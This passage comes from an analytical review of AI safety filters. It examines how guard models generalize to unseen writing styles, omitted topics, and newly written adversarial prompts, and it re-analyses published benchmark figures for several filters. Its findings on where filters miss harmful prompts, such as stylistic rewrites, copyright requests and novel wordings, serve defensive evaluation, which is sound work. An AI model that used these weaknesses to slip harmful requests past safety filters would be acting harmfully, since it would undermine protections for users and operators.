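It isn't clear where the held-out translations are. The training and evaluation portions contain 779,141 translated texts, so holding out at least 10 percent in every language would require about 78,000 texts or more. The evaluation and test portions together have only 32,161, including the English ones. The held-out texts may be outside the release, or the shares may mean something else. The developers publish no results for the seven African languages, which include some of the languages with the least data.

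### Reserving phrases for the test

*Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter design. It describes a model that reads court communications and decides which unit of a public legal office should handle each one. Real examples are scarce and partly protected, so most of the training data is synthetic.

The researchers write a stock of themes, word lists, openings, closings, phrases that convey evidence, and fictitious organizations, then divide it into four partitions for training, validation, threshold selection and testing. No item appears in more than one partition, even as a paraphrase, so memorizing the training phrases doesn't help the model on the test.

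A filter's developer who has, say, 40 role-play setups could reserve ten of them for the test, so that new requests don't appear inside setups the filter was trained on. A fair test of new wordings also requires splitting the data by concept, which keeps all versions of one request together in either the training set or the test set.

Antunes and colleagues also check for shortcuts by requiring that a classifier that sees only surface features, such as length or the presence of a phrase, do no better than chance at predicting the label. They plant known shortcuts to confirm that the check would detect them.

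Another of their checks would be risky for a safety filter. They train a classifier on the training partition and rewrite any template from the other partitions that it assigns to the wrong type of legal act. This removes ambiguous templates, but it may also remove ones that are clear to a person and merely unfamiliar to the classifier, which are the most useful for testing generalization. For a filter, people should check the labels instead.

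The evaluation plan reports results for answer options that appeared in training, tested with new text, separately from results for options that did not appear in training. The researchers will open the final test data only once, after they have fixed the metrics and decision rules, and any model trained afterwards won't count. They have published only a small validation and an early trial on real documents, so there is little evidence yet of how well the design works. A language model helped draft the phrases used in the validation, and no legal expert had reviewed them.

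### Four unseen writing styles

Pinneri and Louizos ran a new-axis-value test on the six filters they had trained to score paraphrases alike. They rewrote chatbot replies in four styles that were not in the training data: Shakespearean English, legalese, overly dramatic prose and pirate talk. The table shows set-level flip rates before and after consistency training, grouped by how the filter scored the original reply.

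| Filter | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 84.9% → 27.3% | 91.3% → 82.3% | 13.3% → 17.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 58.3% → 37.0% | 84.2% → 74.6% | 6.5% → 10.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 27.3% → 16.7% | 88.1% → 78.4% | 49.4% → 30.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 20.0% → 16.7% | 68.9% → 72.0% | 18.9% → 26.9% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 54.6% → 25.0% | 90.7% → 56.3% | 11.5% → 10.2% |
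| ShieldGemma, 9B | 42.3% → 18.2% | 84.4% → 56.0% | 9.7% → 4.0% |

Pinneri and Louizos conclude that the gains generalize and that the trained filters flip significantly less often on unseen styles. The results for confidently unsafe replies support this, since the flip rate fell for all six filters and the average halved, from 47.9 to 23.5 percent. For ambiguous replies, the rate fell for five filters and rose for one. But for confidently safe replies, it fell for only three filters and rose for the other three, including both versions of Llama Guard.

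After training, unfamiliar styles still changed the filters' verdicts far more often than ordinary paraphrases did. The three larger filters changed their verdicts on an average of 0.08 percent of confidently safe replies with ordinary paraphrases and 13.6 percent with new styles. The gap between the two rates grew from 11.4 percentage points before training to 13.5 afterwards. For the three smaller filters, it narrowed from 24.1 to 18.7 points. These gaps are approximate because the two tests may have used different numbers of versions per reply.

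The figures from before and after training may also describe different replies, since training can move a reply from one band to another. For the larger Llama Guard, the rates in the unsafe band require at least 12 replies before training and at least 27 after.

In one of the paper's own examples of a more stable score, the filter still labels the two wordings differently. The original sentence objects to displaying the Mexican flag in the United States, and the new version says the same in pirate talk. Before training, the larger Llama Guard scored the original at 0.21 (unsafe) and the pirate version at 0.85 (safe). After training, the scores were much closer, but the labels had swapped, with the original at 0.56 (safe) and the pirate version at 0.44 (unsafe).

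The same small language model appears to have written both the training paraphrases and the new styles, so the two may share patterns that a human writer would not produce. Pinneri and Louizos acknowledge this risk and call for tests with variants written by people.

### How one-sided data created a false cue

HaloGuard's early multilingual version flagged harmless Chinese sentences because its developers had translated only harmful texts. The rule "Chinese text is unsafe" made no errors on that training data and is much easier to learn than the difference between a harmful request and a harmless one.

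The generalization gap would not have revealed the mistake of flagging all Chinese text. Suppose the earlier filter, trained only on English, caught 95 percent of harmful requests in English and 65 percent in Chinese, a gap of 30 points. A version that flagged all Chinese text would catch every harmful Chinese request and change the gap to −5 points. A tester who measured only detection would report that the problem was solved, but running the filter on 20 everyday Chinese sentences would expose the error.

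A developer can make the same mistake when refilling any cell, such as one for role-play, unless the new texts include harmless examples as varied as the harmful ones.

Balancing the translations helped, but *HaloGuard 1.0* describes it as only a partial fix. The paper compares the smaller model's false-alarm rates of about 23 percent for East Asian languages and for languages in Arabic script with a rate of 4.3 percent for English, but the English figure comes from a different set of tests. In the table that lists the other two rates, the English rate is 22.1 percent, so on this test those two groups produce hardly more false alarms than English does. Only the Indic and Southeast Asian groups are much worse.

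Each of those two groups may be a single language. The developers treat the table as an internal test, separate from PolyGuardPrompts, a public set of prompts in 17 languages, and find it reassuring that the smaller model averages 86.1 on both. But weighting the groups by how many PolyGuardPrompts languages each contains reproduces the table's average F1 scores and false-alarm rates to the first decimal for both models. PolyGuardPrompts has ten European languages besides English, three East Asian ones, and one each for Arabic, Hindi and Thai. The two results are therefore probably the same test reported twice, and the worst rates probably describe only Hindi and Thai. Both use non-Latin scripts, but the results for Chinese and Arabic suggest that script alone isn't the cause.

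The threshold may also have changed between tests. The smaller model's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3 percent on the English benchmarks to 22.1 percent for English in this table, while its miss rate fell from 9.5 to 0.3 percent. A lower threshold would increase false alarms and reduce misses.

### Topics left out of training

There is less evidence about new topics. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) used WildGuardMix, which sorts unsafe prompts into 16 risk topics. The researchers removed selected topics from the training data and tested whether the filter still classified prompts on those topics as unsafe. On three of the four topics tested, it did about as well as a version trained on all the topics. On the fourth, copyright violations, accuracy fell to 62.2 percent.

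The researchers call this result reasonable for a topic the filter wasn't trained on, and conclude that the filter learns general signs of unsafe behavior. That conclusion fits three of the topics. Copyright may be different because the harm depends on who owns a work, which is often unclear from the request. Training on violence and fraud gives a filter little basis for flagging a request for the full text of a novel. If all the test prompts were unsafe, as the aim of the experiment suggests, the filter missed more than a third of them.

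*ProGuard* (2025), which presents a filter for text and images, includes a related test in which researchers removed half the categories from a filter's list. The filter then had to classify each unsafe item under one of the remaining categories or under none of them. Most models did poorly. This skill differs from detection, because a filter may correctly block a request but put it in the wrong category. Correct classification matters to an operator who sends each category to a different team or wants to learn when a new kind of misuse appears.

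### Public benchmarks and newly written prompts

An outsider's prompts can be unfamiliar in several ways at once. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten open filters on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. According to the paper, all ten filters did worse on the new prompts, though it lists scores for only nine filters.

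Those scores measure accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts together, which makes the comparison misleading. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with ten of the 145 new ones. A filter that passes nearly everything therefore gets many public prompts right and few new ones. The last column of the table corrects for this by estimating the gap in detection of harmful prompts alone, using the overall results Young reports for them. Each estimate is a range because the paper doesn't report how many of the ten harmless new prompts each filter got right.

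| Filter | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Accuracy gap | Estimated detection gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.2, 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | −4 to 5 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 3 to 12 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | −6 to 3 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 0 to 9 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 31 to 40 |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 18 to 27 |
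| Nemotron Safety, 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 22 to 31 |
| WildGuard, 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 39 to 48 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 53 to 62 |

The correction removes nearly all of the gap for the larger versions of Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. Llama Guard 3 8B caught only about a fifth of the harmful public prompts, so its detection rate had little room to fall. The gap is real and large for the filters that did best on the public prompts. Qwen3Guard caught about 90 percent of the harmful public prompts but roughly a third of the new ones.

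The accuracy gap is a poor basis for choosing a filter, although Young recommends judging filters mainly by how well they generalize and suggests that the two with the smallest gaps may be better choices for real use. The 5B version of Granite has a much smaller gap than the 8B version, but each caught about half of the new harmful prompts. The 8B version also passed 88.0 percent of harmless prompts, against 65.7 percent for the 5B version. An operator who chose the 5B version for its smaller gap would get many more false alarms and little or no extra protection.

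Here too, consistency did not predict generalization. Young tested five of the filters with seven instruction templates, and Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only one percentage point. Young takes this as a sign of real semantic understanding, but Qwen3Guard also had the largest gap on new prompts.

The sample of new prompts is small, and Young estimates a margin of error of 8.2 points. He also acknowledges that he may have favored prompts he expected to get past the filters. The gap may therefore reflect the new prompts' difficulty as well as their unfamiliarity, and nobody trained a filter on similar prompts to separate the two effects. Young suspects that the filters saw the public prompts in training but notes that this data can't prove it.

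Some labels are also debatable, even though annotators agreed closely (0.89 after correction for chance). Most policies would allow a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, but the paper gives one as an example of a prompt that defeats filters.

### HaloGuard on seven benchmarks

HaloGuard's developers tested their filter on seven public benchmarks and compared it with eight other open filters. The table gives the F1 scores from *HaloGuard 1.0* and the number of style anchors (prompts whose style the generator imitated) that came from each benchmark's training portion.

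| Benchmark | HaloGuard 0.8B | HaloGuard 4B | Best other filter | Style anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 83.7 | 87.4 | 81.0 | None listed |
| Aegis | 86.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 | 2,576 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 87.9 | 89.2 | 86.8 | 30,006 |
| ToxicChat | 83.5 | 84.5 | 75.6 | 5,082 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | None listed |
| HarmBench | 98.7 | 99.2 | 100.0 | None listed |
| WildGuardTest | 95.9 | 96.2 | 88.9 | 49,550 |
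| Average | 90.9 | 92.1 | 87.0 | |

The developers say that they used only the training portions, not the test portions. That rules out direct copying, but a benchmark's training and test prompts usually come from the same sources and have the same style. Four of the seven benchmarks therefore test new wordings in a style the filter was trained on.

Both models have their largest leads on ToxicChat and WildGuardTest, which supplied anchors. But they trail the best competitor on Aegis, which also supplied anchors, and lead on OpenAI's set, which apparently didn't. The smaller model leads PolyGuard-Qwen, the competitor with the best average, by 4.5 points on the four benchmarks that supplied anchors and by 3.2 on the other three. The anchors may have helped, but they don't explain the whole lead. Some competitors had a similar advantage. For instance, WildGuard's developers trained it on the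 dataset that WildGuardTest belongs to.

Of the three benchmarks without anchors, SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench leave little room for improvement, because several filters score 98 or more on both. The table's best evidence of generalization is therefore the OpenAI set, where the smaller model leads the best competitor by 2.7 points and the larger model leads it by 6.4.

On PolyGuardPrompts, HaloGuard's lead mostly disappears. Its larger model scores 88.0 and its smaller one 86.1, against 87.1 for PolyGuard-Qwen. PolyGuardPrompts consists largely of translations from WildGuardMix, and prompts from the same project are HaloGuard's largest source of anchors. HaloGuard's developers therefore overstate the case when they call this a true test on unfamiliar data. Their reason is that the set and their training texts have no English source in common. PolyGuard-Qwen probably has an even greater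 advantage, because its own developers made the test set.

The results for the larger model also conflict. The abstract and one results table give a false-alarm rate of 3.5 percent, with a miss rate of 9.6 percent. Another table gives a false-alarm rate of 4.7 percent and a miss rate of 7.7 percent. These could be results for one model at two thresholds, or for two versions of it. With the first pair of figures, the larger model raises fewer false alarms than the smaller one and misses about as much harm. With the second, it misses less harm but raises slightly more false alarms. The abstract describes the gain as precision rather than recall, while Astroware's model card for the larger model advertises "materially better recall".

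These scores don't show whether the grid helped. The developers credit the twins, the two kinds of harmless data and the varied surface forms, but they haven't published an ablation experiment, which would remove one component and measure the change. HaloGuard also differs from its competitors in its base model, policy, data and thresholds, any of which could account for its lead.

The developers could isolate the grid's effect on training by training two filters on equal numbers of texts from the same generators and anchors. For one filter, they would spread each subcategory's texts evenly over framing, depth and format. For the other, they would leave those choices to the generator. They could then test both filters on a framing that neither had seen and on prompts written by outsiders. If the two did equally well, the grid would still be useful for finding failures, but developers would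 have no reason to organize training data around it.
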